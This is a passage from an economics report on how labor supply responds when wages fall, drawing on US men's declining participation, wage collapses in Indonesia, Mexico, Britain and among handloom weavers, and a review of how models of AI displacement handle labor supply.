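If men who earn $16 lose a quarter of their pay, the curve predicts their employment will fall by 7 points, to 82 percent. If it falls by 10 points, the other 3 points must have a different cause, such as better benefits or worse health. The same percentage cut for men who earn $32 lowers their employment by only 1 point, because few of them were close to quitting.

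Employment fell most among low-wage and less-educated men. Wage changes explain none of the drop between the late 1960s and early 1970s, which Juhn attributes entirely to men offering less work at any given wage, but they predict most of the decline after that. In 1991, Juhn, Murphy and Topel likewise concluded that lower demand for some groups of workers explains most of the rise in men's joblessness since the early 1970s. If less-educated men had only become less willing to work, employers would have had to pay them more to fill jobs. Instead, their pay fell relative to other men's, so employers must have wanted fewer of them.

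The method assumes, however, that a low-wage man would work as much as a high-wage man if he earned as much. Some men earn little and work little because they are ill, and they would still be ill if they were paid more. To the extent this is true, the curve exaggerates the effect of wages.

### Is the response too large?

For men with a high school education or less, participation fell from roughly 92 to 84 percent, a decline of about 9 percent. With the elasticity of 0.25 from the tax studies, their real pay would have had to fall by 30 percent to cause that decline. In Juhn and Murphy's data, husbands in the lowest-paid fifth lost about that much in yearly earnings between 1969 and 1989, but most men without a degree lost less.

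Falling pay looks like a better explanation if we ask only why less-educated men left the labor force in greater numbers than graduates. To explain that difference of 5 percentage points, less-educated men's pay would have had to fall by about 20 percent relative to graduates' pay, and it fell by at least that much.

Whether relative pay is the right measure depends on what men can live on without a job. Suppose a man's wage stays at $16 for twenty years while his parents' income and the benefits he could claim keep rising. His reservation wage rises too, and he may eventually stop working even though his pay never fell. AI could have this effect by holding wages flat while other incomes grow. In the first section's example, by contrast, a worker whose wage stopped growing kept the same hours because nothing else changed.

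The wage explanation fits the years after 1990 less well. Juhn (2002) and the same two co-authors found that when the pay gap between low- and high-wage men narrowed, the gap in their employment stopped widening, as the supply curve predicts. But participation didn't recover in the late 1990s, when low-wage workers' real wages were rising, and it fell again after 2000. Binder and Bound review this evidence in *The Declining Labor Market Prospects of Less-Educated Men* (2019) and argue that falling demand along a stable supply curve can't explain the whole decline. They put more weight on the difficulty of finding new work after losing a job and on changes in marriage.

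### Where the men with routine jobs went

Machine operators, assemblers and clerks do what economists call routine work, which consists of set procedures that a machine can often follow. In *Disappearing Routine Jobs*, Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu (2017) asked which groups stopped doing this work. They compared people of the same age, sex and education in different decades, because someone today who would have taken a routine job in 1979 may never have held one.

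Most of the decline came from a few groups, including young and prime-age men with little education. The same groups account for much of the growth in low-paid service work, such as cleaning and food preparation, and in the number of people without jobs. So some of the men who would once have worked in factories took lower pay, and others didn't work.

Cortes and colleagues then modeled how people choose between occupations and not working, and added better automation technology to the model. Better technology alone explained only a relatively small part of these changes. Lower demand for labor could still have been important, because Chinese imports and other changes also reduced it. But the result is a reason not to blame automation for the whole decline or assume that AI would cause a similar one.

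### Illness and prison

Men outside the labor force most often give illness or disability as the reason. The economist Alan Krueger found in 2017 that nearly half of prime-age men outside the labor force took pain medication on a typical day. Illness clearly keeps many men from working, but it can't easily explain why the number of men outside the labor force has grown recently. The American Institute for Boys and Men reports that disability has become a slightly less common reason over the past 30 years, while school, caretaking and early retirement have become more common. It also warns that some men who cite disability may have lost their jobs for another reason.

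Disability benefits explain little of the decline. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What's behind the decline in male labor force participation*, the president's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that they account for at most 0.5 percentage points of a 7.5-point fall in prime-age men's participation. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. The share of prime-age men on disability insurance rose from about 1 to 3 percent between 1967 and 2014. Maestas and colleagues found that receiving the benefit lowered employment among borderline applicants by 28 percentage points. Applying that effect to the 2-point increase in recipients gives a fall of about 0.6 points.

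Imprisonment affects measured participation in two ways. The CPS leaves out prisoners, so participation looks higher when a jobless man goes to prison. After his release he is counted again, and many employers won't hire someone with a criminal record. Gould, Glynn and colleagues include the lasting damage from mass incarceration among the main causes of the decline since 1979, along with long periods of high unemployment.

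### Better video games

Aguiar, Bils, Charles and Hurst propose in *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* that free time has become more enjoyable. Between 2000 and 2015, the yearly working hours of men aged 21 to 30 fell by about 12 percent, compared with 8 percent for men aged 31 to 55. Younger men spent much of the extra free time on video games and other computer entertainment.

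Young men might have played more video games only because they had more free time. To test this, Aguiar and colleagues estimated how people normally divide extra free time among activities. Gaming grew by more than this would predict, which suggests that games had improved enough to draw men away from both work and other pastimes. In a 2017 draft, they calculated that better games lowered young men's working hours by 1.5 to 3 percent. That is between two-fifths and four-fifths of the gap between the declines in younger and older men's hours, but at most a quarter of the total decline in young men's hours.

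Video games can't explain why participation fell in the 1970s or why 50-year-olds work less. Abraham and Kearney (2020) review why American employment fell after 1999 and consider the evidence on leisure technology too preliminary for a firm conclusion. They find that trade and robots mattered most for the decline within age groups, that disability insurance mattered less, and that prison records and higher minimum wages contributed modestly.

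### Fewer husbands and fathers

Many more men in their twenties and thirties are now unmarried. In Bengali and colleagues' data on men up to age 42, 34 percent of baby boomers were unmarried, compared with 59 percent of millennials. Unmarried men were about 5 to 6 percentage points more likely to be outside the labor force than similar married men. If marriage caused that difference, the 25-point rise in the unmarried share would have lowered participation by 1.2 to 1.5 points.

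Marriage may not be the cause, though, because men with poor prospects are also less likely to marry. A fall in pay could therefore reduce marriage first and work later. An estimate of only the direct effect of wages would leave this out.

Family also affects how a man responds to a pay cut. The hours equation from the first section implies that a father who needs his whole wage to support his family works longer when his wage falls, while a single man whose parents cover his needs works less. As fewer men have families to support, more men are in the single man's position.

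Some fathers leave the labor force to look after their children. Bengali and colleagues find that this has become more common in each generation, but that men with children are still more likely to be in the labor force than men without.

### When work leads to less

Elsby and Shapiro (2012), in *Why Does Trend Growth Affect Equilibrium Employment?*, argue that men may stop working because their future pay looks worse, even if their current wage hasn't changed. A year of work provides both that year's pay and experience that raises later pay.

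Suppose a man earns $30,000 a year and each year of experience adds 2 percent to his pay for the next 30 years. Ignoring interest, working this year earns him $30,000 now and another $18,000 later. If experience adds only 0.5 percent, the later gain shrinks to $4,500 and the total reward for working this year falls by 28 percent, even though his current wage is the same. Slower growth in pay across the economy has a similar effect, because a given percentage raise is worth less when future wages are lower. Less-educated men faced both smaller raises from experience and slower growth in pay.

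This could matter for AI, but the direction of the effect is unclear. In Azar and colleagues' data, starting pay in exposed occupations has fallen most for junior positions, which makes promotion more valuable to a young accountant. But if she expects AI to take over senior accountants' work before she is promoted, she has less reason to enter the profession.

People may also form such expectations long before they start work. Levin and Vidart (2026), in *'Nobody Wants to Work Anymore'*, find that men participate less in the labor force if they grew up when the labor market for men was poor. The effect persists when men move to another state, and experiences in childhood have the largest effect. The 2025 version measures these experiences by the average male wage in a man's state of birth over his lifetime, which predicts participation even after adjusting for current conditions. A man who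 moves to Texas from the declining factory state where he was born might therefore be less likely to work than his Texas-born neighbor.

If they are right, a temporary fall in demand can reduce labor supply decades later, and current wages will explain only part of the response. In Marketplace's *Why are so many men opting out of the labor force?* (2026), Levin suggests that predictions that jobs will disappear may already be discouraging young men from looking for work. That is plausible, but his study doesn't test it.

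### How men without jobs support themselves

Fewer than a quarter of prime-age men outside the labor force have a working wife, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, so most of them don't live on a wife's salary. Among millennial men without children at home, Bengali and colleagues find that those who live with an employed person are 5.7 percentage points less likely to be out of the labor force than those who don't. This suggests that most men who left weren't simply relying on a partner's higher pay. It doesn't prove that another person's income encourages men to work, since employed people tend to live together.

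Others live on disability benefits or with their parents, and many are poor. The Council of Economic Advisers found that more than a third of prime-age men outside the labor force lived in poverty in 2014. In the first section's model, people with so little other income should keep working even at low wages. Some of these men share a home and need less money than the model assumes. Others want a job and can't get one. Gould and colleagues report that participation among men without degrees rose substantially in the strong labor markets of the late 2010s and after the pandemic, which suggests that this group is not small.

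Some of those gains may have come from men returning for higher wages, since employers who can't find workers also raise pay. The gains therefore don't prove that a lack of jobs was the only problem.

### Did the remaining workers put in longer hours?

The men who kept their jobs did not come close to making up for those who left by working longer hours. If participation falls from 92 to 84 percent and unemployment doesn't change, the average workweek has to rise from 40 hours to nearly 44 to keep total hours the same. *Recent trends in U.S. male work and wage patterns* finds that between 1967 and 1992, as average and median wages fell, the average hours of men who worked full time increased only slightly. A larger share of men worked part time.

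Even that small increase is weak evidence that lower pay made men work longer. *The Expanding Workweek?* (Kuhn and Lozano, 2008) found that the share of men regularly working more than 48 hours a week grew most between 1979 and 2006 among well-paid, highly educated men on salaries, and that most of the growth came in the 1980s. These men's pay was rising while less-educated men's pay fell. Long hours may have become more rewarding for the well-paid men because they led to promotion and larger raises.

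Some poorly paid men did work more, and employers may have refused extra hours to others. But among less-educated men as a group, any increase in hours was too small to offset the loss of workers. With an uncompensated hours elasticity of −0.2, a 20 percent pay cut would lengthen a 40-hour week by less than 2 hours, about half the increase needed to offset that loss.

### Why accountants may not follow them

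If a well-paid accountant's pay drops from $40 to $30 an hour, she still earns more than many of the men who stayed in work throughout these decades. On a curve like Juhn's, such a cut would lead few people to quit. But the curve compares different people, and an accountant with savings and a well-paid husband may have a higher reservation wage than a factory worker.

She may also have a mortgage, which would give her a reason to work longer if her employer will let her. A 58-year-old colleague with a paid-off house could retire instead.

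The speed of the pay decline also matters. Participation among the least-educated men fell by about 8 percentage points over half a century. Bengali and colleagues find that each generation generally participated less than the one before it at the same age, so much of the change came from new workers replacing old ones. If AI lowered professional pay within five years, most of those affected would be in mid-career, with homes and spending based on their old salaries. They would probably try to keep their income up. Their children, who would start work at the new wages and without those commitments, may be more likely to participate less, as less-educated men have.

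## What happened when wages fell across a whole economy?

American men without degrees fell behind over half a century, while graduates' pay kept rising. Financial crises in Indonesia, Mexico and Britain lowered real pay in most kinds of work within a few years, which is closer to what AI might do. Few people responded by leaving the labor force, and in Indonesia and Mexico far fewer stopped working than the tax studies would predict. The evidence on hours is weaker. Only some Indonesian data point to much longer hours, and the country's banks had just collapsed, which may also have affected how much people worked.

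New technology didn't cause any of these crises. The best-known case of machines helping to push down an occupation's pay is the English handloom weavers, whose earnings fell by more than half in the early 19th century and never recovered.

### Indonesia in 1998

Indonesia's currency, the rupiah, lost three-quarters of its value within days in January 1998. Consumer prices rose by about 80 percent that year, and rice prices by about 120 percent. Output fell by about 12 percent, according to *Wages, employment and economic shocks* (Thomas, Smith and colleagues, 2002).

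*Economic shocks, wealth and welfare* (Frankenberg, Smith and Thomas, 2003) uses a survey of about 2,000 households, interviewed in late 1997 and again a year later. Real hourly pay fell by about 40 percent for employees and for self-employed people in cities. It fell by only 15 to 20 percent for self-employed people in the countryside, many of whom grew food and could sell it at higher prices. The paper also reports that money wages rose by about 40 percent while prices rose by 80 percent, which would make the real fall only 22 percent (1.4 / 1.8 = 0.78). The 40 percent fall is probably right, because the government's labor force survey gives about the same figure.

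*Labor Market Transitions of Men and Women During an Economic Crisis* (Thomas, Beegle and Frankenberg, 2000) reports that, in the government survey, men's employment rate fell by about 1.5 percent between August 1997 and August 1998, while women's rose by about 0.8 percent. Forecasters had expected the crisis to put 5.4 million people out of work. With the participation elasticity of 0.25 from the tax studies, a 40 percent wage cut would have lowered employment by 12 percent, and a 22 percent cut would have lowered it by 6 percent.

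Many people lost their jobs, but others started working. The share of men in wage jobs fell by about a tenth, while more men worked for themselves. Women mostly went into self-employment or unpaid work in family businesses, such as farms or shops.

The true increase in women's work was probably larger than 0.8 percent. If a woman tells the government's interviewers that she isn't working, they ask her no further questions about work. Interviewers for the household survey go on to ask whether she worked in a family business, and that survey found a much larger increase, mostly in unpaid family work. A wife who starts helping on her husband's farm because his other income has shrunk is an added worker, but the government's interviewers can easily miss her.

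Hours seem to have risen too. Frankenberg and colleagues find that the average household worked 25 more hours a week in 1998 than in 1997, and the average worker about 10 more. Fewer people worked part time, and some full-time workers, especially the self-employed, added many hours. Part of the increase per household came from relatives moving in together to save money, since the average household grew by 7 percent.

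I would not rely on the 10 hours. Self-employed people's hours are hard to measure, and related research by members of the same team found that hours fell. Incomes still suggest that people worked more. In cities, hourly pay fell by about 40 percent, but income per person fell by only about 20 percent. If pay were their only income, people would have had to work a third more to limit the loss to 20 percent (0.8 / 0.6 = 1.33). Frankenberg and colleagues attribute the gap partly to extra work and partly to how they combine individual earnings into household income.

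The increase is surprising if people thought the crisis would pass, because someone who expects her pay to recover should work less now and live on savings or credit. But many Indonesians had neither. Nearly one household in ten had borrowed from a bank or another formal lender in the year before the 1997 interview. Fewer than one in twenty did so the following year, and the typical loan was 45 percent smaller. Frankenberg and colleagues suggest that, instead of borrowing, such households gave up free time during the crisis and planned to take it later.

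Households that owned gold could also sell it, and as many did, the share of rural households with jewelry fell by more than 30 percent. The price of gold in rupiah had risen about fourfold. Families also postponed what spending they could. Spending per person fell by 9 percent on food, but by around 40 percent on health and education.

### Why wages fall further when workers are poor

The economist Seema Jayachandran studied how a lack of savings and credit affects wages. After a drought, Indian landowners want fewer farm laborers. A laborer with savings or a bank nearby can wait for a better year, or at least turn down the worst offers, but one with nothing to live on must take whatever the landowner pays. If most laborers are in that position, the supply of labor hardly shrinks, so the wage falls further.

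In a 2006 article, Jayachandran tested this with farm wages in 257 Indian districts from 1956 to 1987. Rainfall changed harvests independently of how much people wanted to work. Wages rose and fell with the harvest much more in districts with few banks, and in districts that were hard to migrate from. Landowners benefited because labor became cheaper when their crops failed.

This is a mild form of the feedback between labor supply and wages described in the third section. It hurts laborers who can't afford to work less, even if they don't work longer.

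Better banking would help workers less with a lasting wage cut from AI than with a drought. A laborer can borrow during a drought and repay the loan after the next good harvest. An accountant whose pay fell permanently would have to repay the loan out of her lower pay, so borrowing would only postpone the loss. She couldn't escape by moving either if pay had fallen everywhere. A lasting, general fall in wages could therefore put many families in rich countries in a similar position to laborers in districts without banks, unless they have savings or other income.

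### Mexico after 1994

Mexico's peso collapsed in December 1994. Consumer prices rose by almost a third in the first half of 1995, and output fell by 6.2 percent that year. Output then recovered quickly, but Martin (2000), in *Employment and unemployment in Mexico in the 1990s*, reports that real wages in 1998 were still 15 percent below their 1994 level in retail trade, 20 percent below in manufacturing and 21 percent below in wholesale trade.

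Between 1993 and 1995, the number of Mexicans with work rose by 3 percent, whereas an elasticity of 0.25 implies that a 20 percent wage cut would lower employment by about 5 percent. The working-age population was growing by about 2.5 percent a year, so the share of people with work fell slightly. But the labor force grew by 5.7 percent over the two years, at least as fast as the population, so the share fell because people couldn't find jobs, not because they left the labor force. In the larger cities, unemployment rose from 3.1 to 6.7 percent.

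Martin's figures for those cities also separate men from women. The table compares growth in the labor force over three periods of two years.

| Growth in the urban labor force | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–93, before the crisis | 6.3% | 7.8% |
| 1993–95, including the crisis | 3.7% | 8.6% |
| 1995–97, the recovery | 6.6% | 10.9% |

By 1995, the number of women in the workforce was growing only slightly faster than before the crisis, which suggests that families did not send wives and daughters out to work as soon as pay collapsed. The larger increase came during the recovery, when pay was still low but employers were hiring again. Women's participation was already rising before the crisis, so lower pay may explain little of either increase.

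*The Household Response to the Mexican Peso Crisis* (McKenzie, 2001) reaches a similar conclusion from surveys of household spending. Labor supply did not respond strongly, and families coped mainly by changing what they bought, cutting luxuries to protect their spending on some kinds of food.

Yet *Job loss and family adjustments in work and schooling* (Skoufias and Parker, 2006), which followed individual families through the worst of the crisis, finds that wives did enter the labor force when their husbands became unemployed, but finds no such effect on teenagers' work or schooling. Wives could have responded this way without adding much to the total labor force. Urban men's unemployment rate rose by 3.6 percentage points, so even if a fifth of the wives of newly unemployed men had looked for work, the labor force would have gained fewer than one woman per 100 couples.

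Mexico had no unemployment insurance, so most people who lost a job had to find other work quickly. Outside farming, the number of jobs with no benefits, such as paid vacation or social security, rose by 13 percent between 1993 and 1995, while the number with benefits fell by 1 percent. Jobs without benefits had already been growing fast before the crisis, so the increase partly continued an earlier trend.

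The people who stayed unemployed were often better educated. In 1995 the unemployment rate in the larger cities was 8.3 percent for people who had attended high school but gone no further, and 5.5 percent for those with no schooling. Martin concludes that only people with some economic comfort could afford to be unemployed. If AI lowers programmers' wages, those with savings could also be the ones who stay unemployed.

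Poorer households can also use their time to save money. McKenzie and Schargrodsky find that during an economic crisis in Argentina, households limited the harm partly by spending more time shopping around for lower prices. Surveys of paid work don't record this effort, and it takes time that people might otherwise spend working extra hours for pay.

### Britain after 2008

British output fell by more than 6 percent in the recession that began in 2008, but employment fell by only about 2 percent. Blundell, Crawford and Jin (2014) find in *What can wages and employment tell us about the UK's productivity puzzle?* that average real hourly wages fell by about 5 percent between 2007 and 2012. Workers were also becoming better educated and moving into better-paid work, which should have raised the average by about 3 percent. Pay for the same kind of worker in the same kind of job therefore fell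 by about 8 percent.

Between 2010 and 2011, 70 percent of employees who stayed in the same job took a real pay cut. For most of them, pay rose more slowly than prices, but 12 percent had their pay frozen and 21 percent had it reduced in pounds. From 2009 to 2012, real wages fell by about 10 percent both for people with higher education and for those with few or no qualifications.

Two years into the recession that began in 2008, the share of men aged 23 to 64 in work had fallen by 3 percent. It had fallen by 6 percent in the early 1990s recession and by nearly 10 percent in the early 1980s recession, although real wages kept rising in both. The men who lost work after 2008 became unemployed, and the share outside the labor force didn't change. Women's employment followed much the same course as in earlier recessions.

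With an elasticity of 0.25, an 8 percent wage cut would reduce employment by 2 percent, which happens to match the actual fall. But if men had been turning down lower pay, more of them should have left the labor force than did. Total hours fell by about 4 percent, so hours per worker fell by roughly 2 percent. Workers may still have wanted to work longer, since employers with too few orders were probably offering fewer hours.

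Blundell and colleagues think people had become more willing to work at any given wage, and this extra supply helped push wages down. If so, we can't treat all the extra work as a response to lower pay. Britain was raising the age at which women could draw a state pension, which explains nearly all of the rise in employment among women aged 60 to 64 after 2010. The government also began to require lone parents with school-age children to look for work to receive benefits. One evaluation found that this raised the affected parents' employment rate by 7 percentage points within three months.

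Some older people may have worked longer because the crisis made them poorer. Blundell and colleagues estimated how much housing wealth people aged 55 to 74 lost between 2007 and 2009. The fifth of men whose housing losses were largest relative to their wealth were 14 percentage points more likely to be working in 2010–11 than similar men in the fifth with the smallest losses. This is weak evidence that people work more when they lose wealth, because the effect disappeared when the researchers measured the losses over slightly different dates, and stock losses had no clear effect on men's work.

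Even so, employment rose strongly among women aged 65 to 69, who were already past the state pension age. Older people also turned to self-employment, which reached a record 14 percent of all workers in 2012. Many self-employed people earned very little, so some may have been self-employed because they couldn't find a suitable job.

Employers had a reason to keep workers whose pay was falling. Pessoa and Van Reenen (2014), in *The UK productivity and jobs puzzle*, point out that the financial crisis made capital more expensive while labor became cheaper. A firm that can't get a loan for a new machine may keep three people doing the work by hand. Productivity stayed low for years. A later VoxEU article suggests that many of the newly employed were less productive, partly because gig work grew.

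### The handloom weavers

In the late 18th century, new spinning machines made cotton yarn cheap and plentiful, but people still had to weave it by hand. The economic historian Robert Allen argued in 2018 that mechanized spinning gave handloom weavers a period of high earnings, and that their high pay then encouraged inventors and manufacturers to develop the power loom, which could replace them.

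The statistician George Wood estimated in 1910 that cotton weavers earned more than 20 shillings a week around 1805, about 8 in 1820 and about 6 in 1830. Prices fell much less, so a week's earnings bought less than half as much as before. Weavers were paid by the piece, so if they wove at least as much cloth as before, the rate per piece fell by at least 70 percent.

This collapse began before power looms were common enough to explain it. In 1820, Britain had only about 14,000 power looms, compared with around 240,000 handloom weavers, and the weavers' earnings had already fallen by more than half. War had disrupted trade, and the golden age had drawn in many newcomers, since almost anyone could quickly learn to weave plain cotton. By Wood's estimates, the number of weavers rose by about 30 percent between 1806 and 1820, while their pay was falling. Power looms, which numbered about 250,000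 by 1850, then kept pay from recovering.

Weavers probably worked longer as rates fell, but nobody can say by how much. In 1834 and 1835, weavers told a parliamentary inquiry that they worked 14 hours a day or more to earn enough for food. They wanted Parliament to support their wages, so they had a reason to emphasize their hardship, and no survey recorded their hours before and after. Some complained that everyone had to weave more as rates fell, and that the extra cloth lowered rates further. This effect may have mattered while people wove most cloth by hand. Later, when the cost of factory cloth set the price, extra handwoven cloth would have made little difference to it.

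There were still about 240,000 handloom weavers in 1830. Leaving the trade was hard, especially for older men. Factory owners mostly hired women and young people to tend power looms, and a man of 50 who had woven all his life had few other skills. Weaving also let families work together at home, where wives and children could add to the household's income. Many weavers hated the idea of factory work. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, writing about machinery and AI in 2024, draw on the historian E. P. Thompson's account of factories where workers were unhealthy, closely watched and had little control over their day. They add that cotton weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, even as cotton became one of Britain's largest industries.

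The number of weavers fell mainly after 1830, to about 43,000 by 1850. Young people stopped entering the occupation. Similarly, each generation of less-educated American men later participated less in the labor force than the one before.

The weavers' wages collapsed while other British workers' pay held up, so the weavers could find better pay in other occupations. Fan estimates that American workers avoid much of such a loss by changing occupation. The weavers' experience shows that changing occupation can help much less when people are too old to retrain or can't bear the alternative job.

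### The episodes compared

| Episode | Fall in real pay | Men | Women | Hours | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, 1997–98 | About 40% for employees | Employment down 1.5% | Employment up 0.8% or more | Up 10 a week per worker in one study, down in another | Very high inflation, failing banks, dearer food |
| Mexico, 1994–98 | Still 15–21% after four years | Urban labor force grew more slowly until 1995 | Urban labor force grew slightly faster | No clear evidence of a large rise | High inflation, no unemployment insurance |
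| Britain, 2007–12 | 5% on average, 8% for similar workers | Employment down 3% after two years, participation steady | Employment much as in earlier recessions | Down about 2% per worker at first | Recession, costly capital, stricter benefit and pension rules |
| Handloom weavers, about 1805–30 | More than half | Many older men stayed | Many wove at home or took factory jobs | Long days, but no measured change | War, many new weavers, then power looms |

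Pay fell about five times as much in Indonesia as in Britain, but men's employment fell less. Indonesians could work on family farms and had almost nothing else to live on, while British men who lost their jobs could usually claim benefits.

### What an AI-driven fall would share with them

AI could lower pay in many occupations without a financial crisis. That would change how people respond, making longer hours more likely in some ways and less likely in others.

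Most of these wage falls came as a surprise, and many people must have hoped they were temporary. If AI lowers pay permanently, families with savings will have no reason to wait for better pay, so they should be more inclined to work longer than families in Mexico or Britain were.

Much of the fall in real pay came from inflation. Mexican employers could lower real wages by a quarter in six months by leaving money wages unchanged while prices rose by a third. With inflation at 2.5 percent, a pay freeze takes more than four years to lower real pay by 10 percent, and AI may hold inflation down by making services cheaper. Employers can also cut money wages, as British employers did for many people. But if AI took over work faster than employers were willing to cut pay, more people would lose their jobs than in these episodes.

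British firms kept workers partly because new equipment was expensive. If AI systems get cheaper each year, employers will have a reason to replace workers instead, the same incentive that Lancashire's cloth manufacturers had after power looms improved. This is the strongest reason to doubt that employment would hold up as well as it did in Britain.

The crises also destroyed savings as Indonesian banks closed and British house prices fell, which gave people another reason to keep working. An AI boom could instead raise share prices and let some shareholders retire. A family with a mortgage and no shares would have more reason to keep working, like an Indonesian family without gold.

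People in rich countries have more ways to live without a job than people in Mexico or Indonesia did, so they should be more willing to stop working when wages fall. The British case suggests that this matters less than expected for a pay cut of 8 percent, though Britain was making its benefits harder to get at the time. Nobody has observed how people in a country with generous benefits respond to a lasting 20 or 30 percent fall in most people's pay.

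Informal work would probably absorb fewer people than it did in Indonesia, where a woman could help on a farm whose rice was fetching higher prices. A laid-off translator can start working for herself from home the next day, but she would be selling a service that AI has made cheap. She would do better to offer something AI can't, such as child care or house repairs, but many others would be trying to do the same.

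## What do AI displacement models assume about labor supply, and does the evidence support it?

Few people left the labor force when pay fell across Indonesia, Mexico and Britain, but many did in American factory towns that lost their markets to China. Most models of AI and jobs can't represent either outcome because they fix the amount of labor people offer. This assumption only slightly reduces the accuracy of their predictions for average wages over the next few years. It reduces the accuracy of their unemployment predictions more, and could make their predictions badly wrong for a future in which many people live partly on income from capital.

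### How the models treat labor supply

Korinek and colleagues, whose scenarios for 2030 appear in the second section, assume that the labor force grows by 0.33 percent a year with or without AI. In their model, an office worker who loses her job searches until she finds another one. They acknowledge that when employment shifted between occupations in the past, much of the adjustment came from people entering and leaving the labor force.

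*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models wages as AI approaches the ability to do every human task. A single household represents everyone in the model. It owns the economy's capital, supplies the same amount of labor in every period whatever the wage, and "makes no interesting economic decisions".

*GATE* (Erdil et al., 2025) compares two extremes, one in which workers whose tasks AI takes over move smoothly to the remaining tasks, and one in which they leave the labor force permanently.

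*Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?* (Barkan, 2024) criticizes nearly all earlier models of automation for assuming constant employment. Its examples include a 2024 model by Daron Acemoglu that predicts only small productivity gains from AI. In Barkan's own model, people can stop working if the wage is too low. Labor supply can also change in two newer papers. In *Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026), displaced workers can give up looking for work, and in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), a household chooses its hours.

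| Model | Labor supply | What displaced workers do |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues | Labor force unaffected by AI | Search until they find a job |
| Korinek and Suh | Fixed | Move to other tasks at the going wage |
| Acemoglu, as Barkan describes it | Fixed | Stay employed |
| *GATE* | Fixed in one case, shrinking in the other | All find other tasks, or all leave for good |
| Barkan | Households choose, and nobody works below a certain wage | Stop working |
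| Levy Yeyati | Shrinks as people give up | Retrain, or leave for good |
| Esposito and Zhang | A household chooses its hours | Not tracked, because the model counts hours and not people |

### Why modelers hold labor fixed

Assuming a fixed labor force simplifies the math. Every worker who no longer has an office job must be in another occupation or between jobs, so Korinek and colleagues can use output and wages alone to calculate how many people have to change occupation.

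Assuming fixed hours also has an economic justification. If the income and substitution effects of a wage change exactly cancel, people work the same hours at any wage. In the hours equation from the first section, which Barkan also uses, this happens if a person has no income besides her wages and no minimum she must spend to survive.

That roughly describes people who live on their wages alone and earn far more than they need to survive, but AI could raise capital income while it lowers wages. In the extreme case, Korinek and Suh's scenarios with full automation, wages collapse while output grows around ten times as fast as in their business-as-usual scenario. The household owns the capital and so receives that output, yet it keeps working full time for a wage it no longer needs.

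This hardly affects their model's wage predictions, though. Once machines can do every task, a worker can earn only what it would cost to have a machine do the same work, and that cost doesn't depend on how many people want jobs.

Barkan objects that assuming constant employment rules out what people fear most, that AI will leave them without work. This objection applies less to Korinek and colleagues, who fix the labor force but let unemployment rise. In Barkan's own model, one company is the economy's only employer and seller. Once its automation technology becomes productive enough, it dismisses everyone. Total output falls by about 40 percent, but the company's profit rises because it saves more in wages than it loses in output.

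This result depends on the lowest wage that people will accept, because without that limit the company could cut pay instead of jobs. But in Barkan's example, workers earn only slightly more than that minimum before AI arrives, so a pay cut of about 8 percent would make all of them stop working. That implies a labor supply elasticity of more than 11, whereas the tax studies estimate a participation elasticity of about 0.25. Barkan is right that labor supply can change, but assuming a fixed labor force is much closer to the evidence than assuming such a large response.

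### Counting people who give up

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, office workers find it very hard to move into other kinds of work, and unemployment is 11.9 percent in 2030, compared with 3.8 percent in normal times. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed the public about how long such a move would take and converted the answers into the model's terms. By that conversion, the extreme scenario corresponds to a search of about 13 months, compared with 3 in normal times. The model assumes that nobody gives up searching during those 13 months.

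In places hit by Chinese imports, nearly two-thirds of the fall in employment among less-educated people came from their leaving the labor force rather than becoming unemployed. If the same share of the extra unemployed in the extreme scenario left the labor force, about 5 out of every 100 workers would stop looking for work. The unemployment rate would then be about 7 percent instead of 11.9 percent, although just as many people would be without jobs. Labor force participation would fall from today's 62 percent of adults to about 59 percent.

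The unemployment rate would therefore leave out much of the damage. Office pay would also fall less than the model predicts. In the model, it moves toward the level at which employers would hire everyone still attached to office work, including the unemployed. That level would be higher if some of the unemployed stopped looking for work.

### Discouraged workers

In Levy Yeyati's model, people who lose routine jobs to AI join a queue for retraining. They either finish and find non-routine work, or give up and never return. In the simplest version, the rate at which they give up is

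rate of giving up = a + b × pressure on the queue − c × wage

where a, b and c are constants, the pressure on the queue is the number of newly displaced people divided by the number finishing retraining, and the wage is what non-routine jobs pay.

A hypothetical example shows how the rate at which displaced workers give up on retraining affects the size of the workforce. Suppose displaced workers finish retraining at a rate of 50 percent a year, and give up and leave the workforce at a rate of 5 percent. About 1 in 11 will eventually leave. If AI spreads faster and the rate of giving up rises to 25 percent, 1 in 3 will. If AI eventually displaces 20 percent of all workers, the workforce shrinks by about 2 percent in the first case and 7 percent in the second.

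Two economies that automate the same amount of work can end up with different participation rates if one adopts AI faster. Fast adoption first lowers non-routine wages, as retrained workers compete for jobs, and later raises them because fewer people are left in the labor force. Levy Yeyati argues that firms adopt AI too quickly because they ignore the harm to people in the queue, and that better retraining would make faster adoption less harmful.

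The model's weakness is that it assumes how discouragement works instead of deriving it from what people want. In the simplest version, each person's chance of finishing retraining doesn't depend on the length of the queue. The speed of adoption wouldn't affect how many people leave if pressure on the queue and low wages didn't make them give up more often.

The evidence for permanent exit is mixed. Participation in the factory towns was still low nearly two decades after the China shock began. But less-educated American men returned to work in the strong labor markets of the late 2010s and after the pandemic, so exit is not always permanent. The model also leaves out anyone who starts work because a partner has lost income.

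*The Macroeconomics of Automation* (2021), by Nir Jaimovich and three co-authors, models household decisions more realistically by letting people choose between several occupations and not working. It uses the model to compare policies such as retraining and transfers.

### When hours depend on the income effect

Esposito and Zhang's household chooses its hours with the same kind of utility function as the worker in the first section. Its hours follow the rule

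change in hours = 0.5 × (change in wage − σ × change in consumption)

where the changes are percentages and a higher σ means a stronger income effect.

In the paper's main experiment, AI computing becomes 50 percent more efficient, and part of the effort of starting a new business project falls by 25 percent. With σ at 0.6, the wage is 4.4 percent higher after 15 years and consumption is 6.5 percent higher. The rule gives an increase in hours of 0.5 × (4.4 − 0.6 × 6.5), or about 0.25 percent, close to the model's exact result of 0.27 percent. The middle columns of the table show what the first section's formulas give for a person whose only income is wages.

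| σ | Marginal propensity to earn | Uncompensated elasticity | Hours after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | +2.3% |
| 0.6 | −0.23 | 0.15 | +0.3% |
| 1 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.6% |

Whether people work more or less therefore depends on the income effect. However, wages rise in all three cases. Hours fall when people become richer and want more free time, so these results don't show how people respond to a lasting pay cut.

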